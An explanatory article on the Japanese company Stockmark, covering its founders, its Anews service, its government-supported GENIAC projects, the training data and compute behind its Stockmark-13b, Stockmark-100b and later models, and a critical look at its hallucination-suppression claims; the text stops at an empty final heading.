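# Stockmark: its founders and its Japanese language models

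## What is Stockmark, and who leads it?

Stockmark Inc. (ストックマーク株式会社) is a Japanese software company that sells AI tools for business research, mainly to large manufacturers. Tatsu Hayashi and Kosuke Arima founded it on 15 November 2016, and its office is in Minami-Aoyama, in central Tokyo. The business grew around a service that sorts business news. Since 2023, Stockmark has also trained its own large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. This lets them answer questions and write. The largest have about 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The Japanese government supported this work through GENIAC, a programme for domestic developers of AI models.

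### The founders and their colleagues

Hayashi (林達) is representative director and chief executive. Arima (有馬幸介) is a director and the chief technology officer. 原部 (2021), in *価値づくり時代の今、R&Dに求められるビジネス視点*, slides for a seminar on how research departments can use news, listed both as the company's founders. GDEP's *暗黙知まで理解するLLMの実現をNVIDIA AI Enterpriseが後押しする*, a 2026 customer story from a Tokyo supplier of AI computing equipment, gives only Arima that title. The two sources do not really conflict, because the story is based on an interview with Arima and Japanese has no word for "the", so the phrase can just as easily mean "a founder".

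Arima's name appears more often than Hayashi's in material about the models. Arima wrote the comments in the company's 2024 announcements about its 100-billion-parameter model. He also presented the model in September 2024 at the event described in *Final Presentation Session Held for GENIAC Cycle 1 Developers!* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Researchers Takahiro Omi and Kosuke Takahashi co-wrote the company's papers on its models. One of these papers, *Pretraining and Updates of Domain-Specific LLM* (2024), is a case study of a model for Japanese business text.

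The management has also included people from corporate IT. 原部 智哉, who presented the 2021 slides, was then the executive officer in charge of the news service. From 2009 to 2015, 原部 was a systems engineer at the IT company NS Solutions, working on a core business system that took about 1,500 person-months to build. 原部 joined Stockmark in February 2017, three months after its founding, worked on the first version of the news service, and later helped start a sales product, Asales.

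Stockmark had 60 employees in August 2021, which is not many for a company that would be training very large models three years later. *ストックマーク 1,000 億パラメータ規模の独自 LLM 開発を開始* (2024), the company's February announcement of its 100-billion-parameter project, lists joint research and development with the natural language processing group at Tohoku University and with two national research institutes, AIST and RIKEN.

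Stockmark raised 4.5 billion yen (roughly 30 million US dollars at the time) in October 2024, according to *Polaris Capital Group led a JPY4.5bn Series D funding round in Stockmark* (2024), an entry in MergerLinks' deal database. Polaris is a private equity firm. Arima said at the time that the company hoped to invest the money in the core technology of generative AI.

### What the company sells

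Stockmark's other products grew out of Anews, its news service. In 2021 Anews collected about 300,000 articles a day from about 30,000 websites, covering national, trade and local news and announcements from some companies, public bodies and universities. By 2024 Stockmark put the number of sites at about 35,000.

A customer sets up themes, each with its own keywords. Every day Anews delivers new articles that contain those keywords, leaving out the less relevant ones and putting those most likely to interest the reader at the top. It also recommends articles that contain none of the keywords but are closely related to the theme. The rankings depend on what each person and team has read before. Articles that colleagues have commented on appear in everyone's feed, so readers can find out who else in the company knows about a subject.

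The users work in research, product development and new business. They know their technology well but often don't know who else might want it. 原部 recommended news for finding new markets, since patents and papers are better suited to studying a technology in depth. LIXIL, a maker of housing equipment, was one of the customers in the slides. Its research staff used Anews to find technical news from abroad and to look for signs of how homes might change over ten years.

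In 2021 Anews left out patents, academic papers, blogs and social media, and took only the free part of paywalled articles. Stockmark has since widened the range, and in an undated job advertisement it describes services that analyse news, investor relations material, patents, papers and a customer's own documents, drawing on sites in Japanese, English and Chinese. The important addition was the customer's own documents. Stockmark (2024) announced the feature that March, offered it to ten companies for an early trial and planned the general release for May.

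Once a service can search a company's files as well as the news, the next step is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system gives the documents it finds to a language model along with the question, so that the model can draw on them as well as on its training. In *ストックマーク 1,000 億パラメータ規模の独自 LLM を公開* (2024), its May announcement of the finished 100-billion-parameter model, Stockmark said it planned to turn Anews into a RAG platform for all of a customer's business information, internal and external. It also offered to prepare customers' data for RAG, develop models for single companies and build applications on top.

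By 2026 the emphasis had moved. GDEP gives Stockmark's main businesses as two newer products and does not mention Anews at all:

- Aconnect is an AI agent for research and development staff at manufacturers, meant to support their decisions. Stockmark supplies it over the cloud.
- SAT, short for Stockmark A Technology, is partly a service. A specialist team works alongside a customer to bring AI into its operations, which includes turning company documents into data that an AI system can use. Arima told GDEP that SAT also meets a growing demand from customers who want to run such tools in a private environment.

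Stockmark's sales case relies on a questionable figure for the time workers spend gathering information. Arima told GDEP that engineers in manufacturing research can spend only about 35% of their working hours on research and development, and that gathering information takes up the other 65% or so. GDEP gives no source. In its February 2024 announcement, Stockmark cited a report by the market research firm IDC for the same 65%, but that figure covers white-collar workers in general and combines gathering information, searching for documents and writing them, which together take 26 hours a week. The report's title places the study in Western Europe. When 原部 cited the report in 2021, the figure for gathering information alone was seven hours a week, which is under a fifth of a 40-hour week. Arima's figure probably comes from IDC, and if so, it greatly overstates the time spent gathering information.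 Large companies pay for the service, so the need is presumably real, but gathering information probably doesn't take 65% of an engineer's week.

### Why a news-search company trained a language model

An LLM learns from enormous quantities of text, which developers count in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Anews collected 300,000 articles a day, or about 110 million a year. The usable amount must be smaller, because news sites reprint each other and the paywalled articles came in only as fragments. Still, Stockmark had spent seven years collecting, cleaning and sorting this Japanese business text. In February 2024, it argued that other developers' models had seen too little such text on business and current affairs, and that business users found their answers on those subjects inaccurate.

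The company also had experience with an earlier kind of language model. To track which firms were active in a field, its software had to recognise company names in running text, which is difficult because the same word can name a firm in one sentence and mean something else in the next. By 2021 Stockmark had a method for this based on BERT, a model released by Google in 2018 that takes a word's context into account. Stockmark's model with 100 billion parameters was a very large jump from that work.

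Stockmark wrote in February 2024 that about 25% of the companies in the Nikkei 225, the main index of the Tokyo stock market, used its products (around 56 firms), and that it had feedback from 300 large companies. The job advertisement lists customers including Panasonic, Hitachi, Ajinomoto, Mizuho Bank, Mitsubishi Corporation, Suntory and Teijin. The figures and the list both come from Stockmark, and "use" could mean one department with a few accounts. Panasonic also began working with Stockmark in July 2024 on putting the new model to use, according to NEDO's *厳密さが要求されるビジネス用途におけるハルシネーションを大幅抑止した基盤モデル*, a summary of Stockmark's first GENIAC project.

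Stockmark presented the model as an answer to complaints about hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. The company defines hallucination slightly differently, as an AI confidently giving an answer that its training data cannot justify. The two definitions usually agree, but a model that repeats a mistake in its training data is hallucinating only by the first. In the same announcement, Arima used the word in its ordinary sense, to mean information with no basis in fact.

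Stockmark had the text, some of the skills and a set of buyers with a known problem, but these only partly explain why it built its own model. A developer can put a company's text into a model in two ways. Pretraining from scratch starts with random values and teaches the model everything, including grammar. Continual pretraining takes an existing model and trains it further on new text to add knowledge or a language. Either way, a shorter stage called instruction tuning usually follows, in which example questions and answers teach the model to follow requests. Continual pretraining costs far less, and Stockmark could have used it to add its news archive to somebody else's published model. For the 100-billion-parameter project, it chose to start from scratch and kept continual pretraining for later updates with newer news. Pretraining from scratch takes a great deal of computing power, and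 the government helped with this.

### How GENIAC works

METI runs the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) with NEDO, the public agency that funds research in energy and industrial technology. The programme aims to improve Japan's ability to develop foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products are built. Stockmark joined through a NEDO call for proposals under an older programme for communications systems beyond 5G. The call's title describes it as a subsidy (*josei* in Japanese), so the model remained the company's own project, with public funding.

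The main benefit is computing power. Training a large model uses hundreds of specialised processors for weeks or months, and few start-ups can pay for that alone. In the first cycle, cloud companies supplied the machines, and executives from Google Cloud and Microsoft spoke at the closing event as providers. Selected developers are also introduced to companies that might use their models, holders of useful data, and global technology firms. They can attend community events where developers compare notes, and they receive an evaluation of their finished models' performance. GDEP adds support for building datasets.

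In return, they work to a short timetable. Stockmark's first project had six months, from 15 February to 15 August 2024, to assemble training and test data, train a model from scratch, evaluate it, and then check whether further pretraining could teach it new facts. Each cycle ends with a public session in Tokyo where the developers present their work.

METI and NEDO supported ten developers in the first cycle, including Stockmark, Fujitsu, the start-ups Sakana AI and Preferred Elements, the National Institute of Informatics and a University of Tokyo laboratory. METI (2025) listed nineteen participants in the second cycle, again including Stockmark, and a couple of them were joint entries by two firms. According to *ハルシネーションを抑止したドキュメント読解基盤モデルの構築*, NEDO's summary of Stockmark's second-cycle project, the resulting model was to go into Anews and SAT. GDEP reports that Stockmark also won a place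 in the third cycle.

Stockmark's repeated selection shows that the programme's organisers found its proposals worth backing in open competition. It doesn't measure the quality of the models, because the organisers choose developers before the models exist. The developers vote on five awards at the end of each cycle, and Stockmark won none in the first two cycles, though several of those awards were for qualities such as presentation and community spirit, which have little to do with model quality. Ken Otani of Microsoft Japan cited Stockmark's focus on companies' internal problems as a good example of a wider move from general models to specialised ones. Microsoft was supplying computing resources to the programme, so he had reason to speak well of its participants.

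By 2026 GENIAC was funding more than models, with a new strand for making manufacturers' data "AI-ready", or converting it into a form AI systems can learn from. NEDO's *製造業データ等の AI-Ready 化に関する研究開発（GENIAC） 実施予定先一覧* lists nine planned recipients, including Hitachi and Stockmark. Stockmark's project is to organise unstructured manufacturing data and build an AI agent that interviews people to record their unwritten know-how. Sixteen large companies are working with it, including Itochu, Kobe Steel, Sumitomo Chemical, Lion and Teijin, which was already on the customer list in the job advertisement. Stockmark now wants text that news sites don't carry, and it has to get it from companies like these.

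## How did Stockmark build its models, and what did GENIAC pay for?

Stockmark released a model with 1.4 billion parameters in August 2023 and its first large model, Stockmark-13b, that October. On Stockmark-13b's page at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, the company credits a support programme for LLM developers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Government support through GENIAC began in February 2024 with Stockmark-100b, so GENIAC did not pay for the two earlier models.

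The larger models have had different starting points and different backers:

| Released | Model | Starting point | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Stockmark-13b | From scratch | AWS |
| May 2024 | Stockmark-100b | From scratch | GENIAC, first cycle |
| June 2025 | Stockmark-2-VL-100B, which reads documents | Stockmark's own text model, plus training on images | GENIAC, second cycle |
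| September 2025 | Stockmark-2-100B, final version | From scratch | GENIAC, second cycle |
| March 2026 | DocReasoner, which reads documents | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Probably GENIAC, third cycle |
| July 2026 | Another document-reading model | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Possibly GENIAC |

### Stockmark-13b

Stockmark trained this model on about 220 billion tokens of Japanese text. Here is where the text came from, in billions of tokens, next to the figures for the much larger model that followed:

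| Source | Stockmark-13b | Stockmark-100b |
|---|---|---|
| Business web pages that Stockmark collected | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| Patents | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| CC100 | 10.9 | none |
| mC4 | 53.2 | 52.6 |
| Common Crawl | 112.9 | 203.7 |
| English text | none | about 606 |
| Total | about 220 | about 910 |

Common Crawl is a public archive of the web, and CC100 and mC4 are cleaned collections of pages from it. About 80% of Stockmark-13b's training text therefore came from general web pages. The other 20% or so was mostly patents, and the rest was business pages.

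The 9.1 billion tokens of business pages seem few for a company that had been collecting news for seven years. If an article averages 500 tokens, which is a guess, they equal about 18 million articles, or two months of Anews's collection in 2021. *Pretraining and Updates of Domain-Specific LLM* describes how the company's researchers picked publicly available pages by web address and keyword, in fields such as chemistry, materials, engineering and economics, so much of the news archive may not have qualified.

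The researchers then filtered the text in three steps:

1. They removed documents in other languages. One program guessed the language of each document, and a second one checked the uncertain cases.
2. They removed text that wasn't made of sentences, such as menus, dates and bare web addresses. A useful clue was the Japanese full stop (。), which ordinary prose has and a menu doesn't.
3. They removed exact copies of documents, and any sentence that appeared more than 15 times.

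The last step is rather weak at removing duplicate news articles. If ten sites reprint an article and each adds its own headline, no two documents are identical and no sentence exceeds the limit of 15 occurrences, so all ten copies stay in the data.

The model was trained on most of the text once, but on the business pages and Wikipedia twice. The researchers wanted more clean, relevant text to offset the noise in the web collections, and they considered Wikipedia clean and rich in business subjects. The second pass raised the share of business pages from about 4% to about 8%.

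The model has the same design and settings as the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Stockmark did not reuse Meta's trained parameters and started from random values instead. Training took 30 days on 16 AWS machines with Trainium, Amazon's own machine-learning chip.

Omi, Takahashi, Arima and colleagues (2024), in *ビジネスのドメインに対応した日本語大規模言語モデルの開発*, compared four sets of example questions and answers for instruction tuning. Three were translated from English and had roughly 15,000 to 89,000 examples each, some of which made no sense in Japanese or dealt with topics unfamiliar in Japan. The fourth, Ichikara, had only 1,003 examples at the time, but people had written them in Japanese. It came first or tied for first on both tests. Ichikara came out of a joint project between the research institute RIKEN and companies including Stockmark. RIKEN's AI centre, RIKEN AIP (2023), announced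 the release of the tuned model in November 2023.

### Why start from scratch at 100 billion parameters?

Stockmark said it built its next model mostly because other developers' models were trained on too little business text. It also wanted to show that a foundation model could be reliable in a field that demands a strong grasp of language, and to build the model with the most business knowledge.

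These are good reasons to train on more business text, but Stockmark could also have done that through continual pretraining. Its researchers published some evidence for that approach in the same year. They found that Japanese models built on Llama 2 were better than Stockmark-13b at answering questions from a supplied page, and thought the likely cause was Llama 2's larger training set. Meta had used 2 trillion tokens, about nine times as many as Stockmark. The researchers did not train Llama 2 further on business text, which they left for future work.

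There are stronger arguments for starting from scratch. The developer decides everything that goes into the model and can release it on any terms. NEDO notes that Stockmark-100b has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the model, including commercially. The team also learns how to do the whole job, which matters to a programme like GENIAC, and it would have learned less by starting with Meta's parameters.

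Stockmark's description of the finished model doesn't match the training data. In its May 2024 announcement, the company wrote that pretraining centred on Japanese business data it had collected itself. But the model's page lists 8.8 billion tokens for Stockmark's business pages, about 1% of the 910 billion. Adding patents brings the share to about 5%. Even if the model was trained on the business pages twice, as Stockmark-13b was, they would make up only about 2%.

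Two-thirds of Stockmark-100b's training text was English, from a public collection named RedPajama. The amount of Japanese text grew by only 37% between the two models, while the parameter count grew nearly eightfold, so Stockmark presumably used English to make up for a shortage of Japanese text. The English text probably helped the model, since much general knowledge is easier to find in English. But Stockmark-100b was a general bilingual model with some extra business text.

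### What the first cycle's computing power bought

Stockmark trained Stockmark-100b on 48 of Google Cloud's A3 machines. Each has eight H100s, NVIDIA's leading AI processor at the time, for a total of 384. Stockmark says the run took about seven weeks. The company used Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's program for splitting one model across many processors, and again followed the design of Llama 2.

A standard approximation shows how big a step this was. For each token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training program performs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. The total is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens:

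- Stockmark-13b: 6 × 13 billion × 220 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations
- Stockmark-100b: 6 × 100 billion × 910 billion ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

The second run took about 32 times as much computation. It used about five times as many machine-days (48 machines for 49 days, against 16 for 30), and each machine did about six and a half times as much work per day. GENIAC gave Stockmark access to more machines, but the machines' greater speed accounted for more of the increase.

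The published figures are consistent with each other. They imply that each H100 performed about 340 trillion operations per second, around a third of its advertised maximum, which is normal for a run of this size. The run took about 450,000 processor-hours in total. At an assumed price of $5 an hour, that would be about $2.3 million, though the real price could easily be half or double that. That would have been a lot for a start-up to spend on one attempt.

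The same figures suggest that Stockmark-100b was too big for its data. It had only about 9 tokens of text per parameter, compared with about 17 for Stockmark-13b. A common rule of thumb, from research at DeepMind in 2022, is that a fixed amount of computation gives the best model at around 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, Stockmark could have used the same computation to train a better model with about 67 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which would also have been cheaper to run. The rule is only approximate, and Stockmark had committed to 100 billion parameters when it joined the programme.

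The model's size also caused engineering trouble. When hundreds of processors work together for weeks, some will fail, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume. In slides for GENIAC's midterm event, Stockmark gave the size of one checkpoint as 1.3 terabytes. The finished model takes only about 0.19 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter. The rest is the optimizer state, the training program's running record of how it has been adjusting each parameter. A common set-up needs 14 bytes per parameter in total, which comes to 1.35 terabytes for the model's exact count of 96.2 billion parameters. By the same arithmetic, a checkpoint of Stockmark-13b would have been about 0.18 terabytes.

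Frequent saves of files that size take up time and storage, but if the team saves less often, it loses more work in each crash.

Arima said that many unexpected faults appeared that had not occurred at around 10 billion parameters, and that hardly anyone in the world had built a model of this size from scratch and published it. Arima didn't describe the faults in the announcement, but credited GENIAC's office with helping the team overcome them. Stockmark developed the model as part of joint research with AIST and released it on 16 May 2024, three months into the six-month project. Users had downloaded it about 10,000 times by the time of NEDO's summary. The model also led to work with Panasonic on a version for Panasonic's staff, which GENIAC (2026) presents as one of the programme's success stories.

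### The second cycle: a new text model and a document reader

In the second cycle, Stockmark trained a new text model from scratch, about the same size as Stockmark-100b, then taught it to read images so it could handle the documents companies use, which are full of charts, tables and diagrams. According to NEDO, the model was trained on H100s in two stages, first on 2 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and computer code, then on 10 million pairs of images and text, some of them from Stockmark's own collection of documents.

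Stockmark first released its text model, Stockmark-2-100B, as a beta version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, then released the final version on 24 September 2025. The final version was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, of which 60% were English, 30% Japanese and 10% code. The Japanese portion was about 600 billion tokens, roughly twice as many as were used for Stockmark-100b. The computation also roughly doubled, to 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the rule of thumb. NVIDIA's *Stockmark-2-100B-Instruct* (2025) reports that the final version follows instructions better and can take in 32,000 tokens at a time, enough for a long report.

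Omi writes in *Stockmark-2-100B-Instruct-beta* that the Japanese examples used to train the beta to follow instructions came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Stockmark also trained the final version on synthetic examples, first with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and then with direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.

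So Stockmark pretrained Stockmark-2 from scratch, but some of the later training used examples written by Alibaba's model. Developers often use one model to write examples for another because it is much cheaper than paying people. It is still a big change from Stockmark-13b, for which a thousand examples written by people had worked better than tens of thousands of translated ones. It is also especially risky for a company that wants to suppress hallucination, because Stockmark's model learns any factual errors in the examples that nobody catches.

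Stockmark-2-VL-100B, the document reader, came out in June 2025 ("VL" stands for vision-language). It follows LLaVA-OneVision, a published design with three parts. An image encoder converts a picture of a page into numbers, a small connecting network converts those numbers into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. The developers first tried the design with a small Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters, which is less expensive to experiment with than a full-size model.

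Stockmark used synthetic data from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B to train the beta version of the document reader, so it released that version under Alibaba's Qwen licence. The beta of the text model had kept the MIT licence. The Qwen licence took away some of the freedom that pretraining its own model from scratch was supposed to give Stockmark.

### The third cycle, and building on other companies' models

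Stockmark-2-VL-100B could not interpret every document. Arima told GDEP that the hard cases required tacit knowledge, which experienced people have but nobody has turned into data. For example, an engineering drawing may make sense only to someone who knows why engineers in that factory draw things a certain way.

For its third-cycle GENIAC project, Stockmark proposed two vision-language models of about 30 billion parameters each, according to NEDO's *競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発*, a set of one-page plans from the cycle's participants. The first would read business documents in general. The second would build on the first and specialise in manufacturing, using manufacturing documents that Stockmark would collect and synthetic ones it would generate. Stockmark planned to publish some of the results and sell access to the models.

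In March 2026 Stockmark released DocReasoner, a model with 32 billion parameters for manufacturing documents such as technical drawings and experimental reports. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it can convert a page into structured data or a drawing of a molecule into standard chemical notation. It very probably came out of the GENIAC project, because its size, subject and timing closely match the plan. According to Featherless' *Stockmark-DocReasoner-Qwen2.5-VL-32B* (2026), a page from a company that hosts AI models, Stockmark developed the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct rather than training it from scratch.

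Four months later, on 15 July, Stockmark released another document-reading model, this time built on an American one, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. NVIDIA (2026), which makes Nemotron, confirmed this the same day. A public announcement that names a partner is good evidence of which base model was used, even though NVIDIA has an interest in promoting Nemotron.

Stockmark has therefore largely stopped training its newest document models from scratch, which looks like the right decision. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, nine times as many as Stockmark-2 had. Stockmark can't match that, even with government help, and it doesn't have to if Alibaba and NVIDIA give their models away. Those companies lack Japanese factory documents and people who know what the documents mean, and Stockmark can add these at a small fraction of the cost.

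The smaller size also benefits customers, including manufacturers who want to keep the system on their own premises. NVIDIA tested Stockmark-2-100B on four H100s. A 32-billion-parameter model, compressed to one byte per parameter, takes up about 32 gigabytes and fits on one H100.

The change has drawbacks. Stockmark can't choose or inspect everything Alibaba put into Qwen, and it depends on other companies to keep publishing good models on acceptable terms. The change also weakens one of the original arguments for public support, that Japan needs companies able to build such models themselves. Stockmark has twice built a 100-billion-parameter model itself, and its team still has that experience, but such experience goes out of date quickly.

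GENIAC now evidently pays for adapting existing models as well as building new ones. In the same set of plans, Airion proposed to adapt an existing model to write control programs for factory machines, and Nomura Research Institute intended to choose among several open models and train them for finance. Others still planned to train on a large scale, including the internet company Rakuten, which proposed to use 4 to 5 trillion tokens.

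The main purpose of the May 2026 project with 16 large companies is to prepare data. Arima expects even the companies' confidential documents and their workers' know-how to be scarce, so the team may use NVIDIA's software to generate artificial examples from them. It already does this for drawings and flowcharts, which are hard to find in large numbers on the public internet.

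## Do the models suppress hallucinations?

Nobody has published a measurement of whether Stockmark's models suppress hallucinations. Stockmark mostly reports accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Its models did well on the company's own questions about business news, but a model can get most questions right and still make up answers to the rest.

The claim that Stockmark's models suppress hallucinations dates from February 2024, when the company set a target of a hallucination "suppression rate" of 90% or more. Stockmark didn't define that rate in its announcement and promised a correct-answer rate above 90% in the headline, so it seems to have treated the two as the same. Three months later, Stockmark-100b scored 0.90 on Stockmark Business Questions, the company's own test, against 0.64 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. NEDO recorded the target as met and credited the project with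 greatly suppressing hallucination.

A suppression rate would more naturally mean the percentage by which a new model reduces false answers compared with another model. By that definition, Stockmark-100b's results are good but below 90%. On the 50-question test, it got 5 wrong and GPT-4 Turbo got 18, a reduction of 72%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.44, or 28 wrong, in the slides that Stockmark showed at GENIAC's midterm event, and the reduction compared with that model is 82%.

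### The 50 questions

The questions cover current affairs, company activities, social issues and business trends. Some, such as which country joined NATO in April 2023 after Russia invaded Ukraine, have one short answer. Others require an explanation, such as what carbon neutrality is, or what a dark store is (a warehouse that only fills online orders).

One researcher marked every answer in *Pretraining and Updates of Domain-Specific LLM* as right or wrong. A right answer had no factual errors and followed any instruction in the question, such as to give only one example. Marking by hand makes sense because automatic scores that count matching words can miss a wrong name in an otherwise correct sentence. But a question such as "What is carbon neutrality?" leaves a lot to the marker's judgement, and the paper mentions no second marker.

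One of the questions was which two American banks failed in March 2023. The models answered as follows:

- Stockmark-13b: Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which is correct
- LLM-jp-13b: Wells Fargo and Bank of America
- PLaMo-13b: Bank of America and Citigroup
- Weblab-10b: Bank of America and Wells Fargo
- GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 version: "Regional Asahi Bank" and "Centry National Bank", apparently invented names
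- GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version: no specific information was available

The last answer comes from an earlier round of testing by Omi and colleagues.

### How much a score of 0.90 proves

The test has only 50 questions, so Stockmark-100b might have scored rather differently on another 50 of the same kind. The 95% interval is about 0.79 to 0.96 for Stockmark-100b's score of 0.90, and about 0.50 to 0.76 for GPT-4 Turbo's 0.64. These intervals don't overlap, so Stockmark-100b was very likely more accurate than that version of GPT-4 Turbo on the subjects in this test.

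*Pretraining and Updates of Domain-Specific LLM* reports a score of 0.78, not 0.64, for a GPT-4 Turbo preview from November 2023. A different model version, prompt or grader could explain the gap. Stockmark-100b leads by thirteen questions if the score is 0.64 and by six if it is 0.78, and a lead of six could easily be chance.

Stockmark-13b's score varied even more, although its pretraining stayed the same. When Omi and colleagues compared sets of instruction-tuning examples, it scored 0.70, 0.72 and 0.80 with the three translated sets and 0.86 with Ichikara. They suspected that noisy examples damage the way a model stores knowledge. In the later paper, which lists about 10,000 Ichikara examples, the score reached 0.90.

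Stockmark-13b caught up with Stockmark-100b, which had taken about 32 times as much computation. This was harder to see in the May 2024 slides, which listed Stockmark-13b at 0.80, although the company's researchers had published the 0.86 figure in March. Stockmark-100b may well be better in other ways, but this test provides no evidence that the extra size reduced errors.

### Accuracy is not the same as hallucination

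Suppose three models take the test. The hallucination rate here is the share of all 50 questions to which a model gives an invented answer.

| | Right | Invented | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Model B | 45 | 0 | 5 | 0.90 | 0% |
| Model C | 32 | 0 | 18 | 0.64 | 0% |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but a user can trust all of B's answers without the checking that all of A's require. Model C has the same score as GPT-4 Turbo and never gives misleading answers. For a business that can't tolerate mistakes, C may be more useful than A.

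Something like this happened with the bank question, where the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo declined to name any banks and the January 2024 version made two up. Neither answer counts as correct. Over the whole test, the January 2024 version scored higher, 0.54 against 0.42. Neither this one question nor the scores can show which version hallucinated more overall.

Higher accuracy is still some evidence that a model hallucinates less, because a model with more knowledge has fewer gaps to fill with invented answers. If two models answer every question, the one with fewer wrong answers hallucinates less. Most of the models did answer the bank question, correctly or not. If Stockmark-100b and GPT-4 Turbo answered every other question too, the hallucination rate was 10% for Stockmark-100b and 36% for GPT-4 Turbo.

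Stockmark also claimed in May 2024 that Stockmark-100b outputs "I don't know" when it can't answer a question. This is a good goal, but the announcement doesn't include a figure for how often it happens. The published test prompt didn't encourage this behavior, since its only instruction was to answer briefly. Someone could easily measure it by mixing real questions with unanswerable ones, such as last year's profit at a made-up company, and counting both the invented answers and the needless refusals.

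### The effect of recent news

Stockmark-13b's training text stopped at September 2023. To see whether they could update the model, the researchers trained it further on business articles from October and November. They then wrote ten questions on topics that people searched for much more often in those months. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0.30 to 0.90.

The model answered three of the ten questions correctly before the update and nine after it. Ten questions are very few, but the jump is too big to put down to luck. The update trained the model on news, without making it larger or training it to be more careful.

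Such an update risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. The researchers measured this by loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. Training on new articles alone lowered the loss on new articles from 2.25 to 2.05 but raised the loss on the original kind of text from 2.11 to 2.19. The loss on the original text rose less when the researchers mixed in older articles, to 2.14 with an amount equal to 10% of the new articles and to 2.12 with 30%. The model learned the new material just as well with either amount.

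Omi and colleagues recommend about 10%, and warn that training on new articles alone can also reduce accuracy. Their results don't support the warning. On the 50 older questions, the model scored 0.90 before the update and 0.92 after training on new articles alone, a difference of one question. If the model forgot anything, it was too little for this test to detect. But a news service would have to update its model repeatedly, and small losses could add up. The researchers left repeated updates for later work. Stockmark's first GENIAC project was also meant to test updates on the 100-billion-parameter model, but NEDO's summary has no result for that part.

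The experiment suggests that much of the high score on the 50 questions came from training on recent text. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended in September 2021, according to OpenAI, so unlike Stockmark-13b's, it could not have included text about a bank failure in 2023.

Two other models based on Llama 2 show the same pattern. Llama 2 itself scored 0.24, which isn't surprising, since only 0.1% of its training data was Japanese, according to Sugimoto's *Exploring Open Large Language Models for the Japanese Language*. ELYZA-japanese-13b, which was trained on some additional Japanese text, reached only 0.32. Swallow-13b was trained on much more, including Japanese web pages collected up to 2023, and reached 0.78 without any special focus on business.

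Recency can't fully explain the result, because the GPT-4 Turbo preview had training data up to April 2023 and also scored 0.78. Stockmark's business text probably helped with the remaining six questions or so, especially those about Japanese companies.

The advantage of training on recent text doesn't last. Stockmark-13b scored 0.90 on the older questions, but within two months of its cut-off it was getting seven out of ten new ones wrong. The paper doesn't break down those wrong answers. If most were confidently made up, like the other models' answers about the banks, then Stockmark-13b was hallucinating most of the time about the latest news, which is what Anews customers pay for.

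### What happens when the model has the document

The researchers also tested RAG, the usual remedy for stale knowledge. They gave each model the question and the first 1,000 characters of a web page. In one version a search engine chose the page, and in the other a person chose one that contained the answer.

| Model | No page | Page chosen by search engine | Page chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
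| Stockmark-13b | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Swallow-13b | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| ELYZA-japanese-13b | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Llama 2 13b | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Stockmark-13b did worse when it was given a page to consult than when it answered from memory. With a page found by a search engine, it gave wrong answers to at least eight questions that it had answered correctly from memory, presumably because irrelevant pages misled it. Even with the right page, it did no better than Llama 2, which had almost no Japanese in its training data. The GPT-4 Turbo preview improved with both kinds of page.

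The prompt instructed the model to use the page if it contained the answer, and otherwise to state that the page lacked the answer and then respond from its own knowledge. That fallback suits a quiz, but a cautious business tool might do better to report only that the answer is missing.

These results are the most relevant in the paper to Stockmark, which planned to turn Anews into a RAG platform, and they are much less flattering than the 0.90 it advertised. That score was for answers from memory, but Stockmark's customers mostly want answers from documents. The results are for Stockmark-13b, and the larger model may be better at answering from documents.

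### General tests of the text models

Stockmark also ran Stockmark-100b on Japanese Vicuna QA, a public set of open-ended questions. It scored 6.0, ahead of Swallow-70b at 5.6 and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 at 5.1. The company left out maths and coding, which reduced the set to 60 questions. Text-davinci-003 is also an odd choice of rival, because it dates from November 2022 and was much weaker than GPT-4 Turbo, which the company included in its own test.

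Stockmark-13b averaged 0.55 on seven standard Japanese tasks, the best of the models in the comparison that were trained from scratch. Nekomata-14b, which a Japanese company built on an Alibaba model, averaged 0.68. The researchers tried several prompts for each task and kept the highest score. In the earlier round, when they kept the lowest score, Stockmark-13b ranked low among its rivals, so its results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

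Outside leaderboards add little evidence about hallucinations. Sugimoto, a researcher at NTT Communications, looked at the Nejumi leaderboard in spring 2024 and found Japanese models below GPT-4. Nejumi combined language tasks with Japanese MT-bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions on subjects from writing to maths. Stockmark-2-100B later scored 7.87 out of 10 on Japanese MT-bench, according to NVIDIA. The benchmark measures general ability and doesn't count made-up facts separately.

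### The document readers

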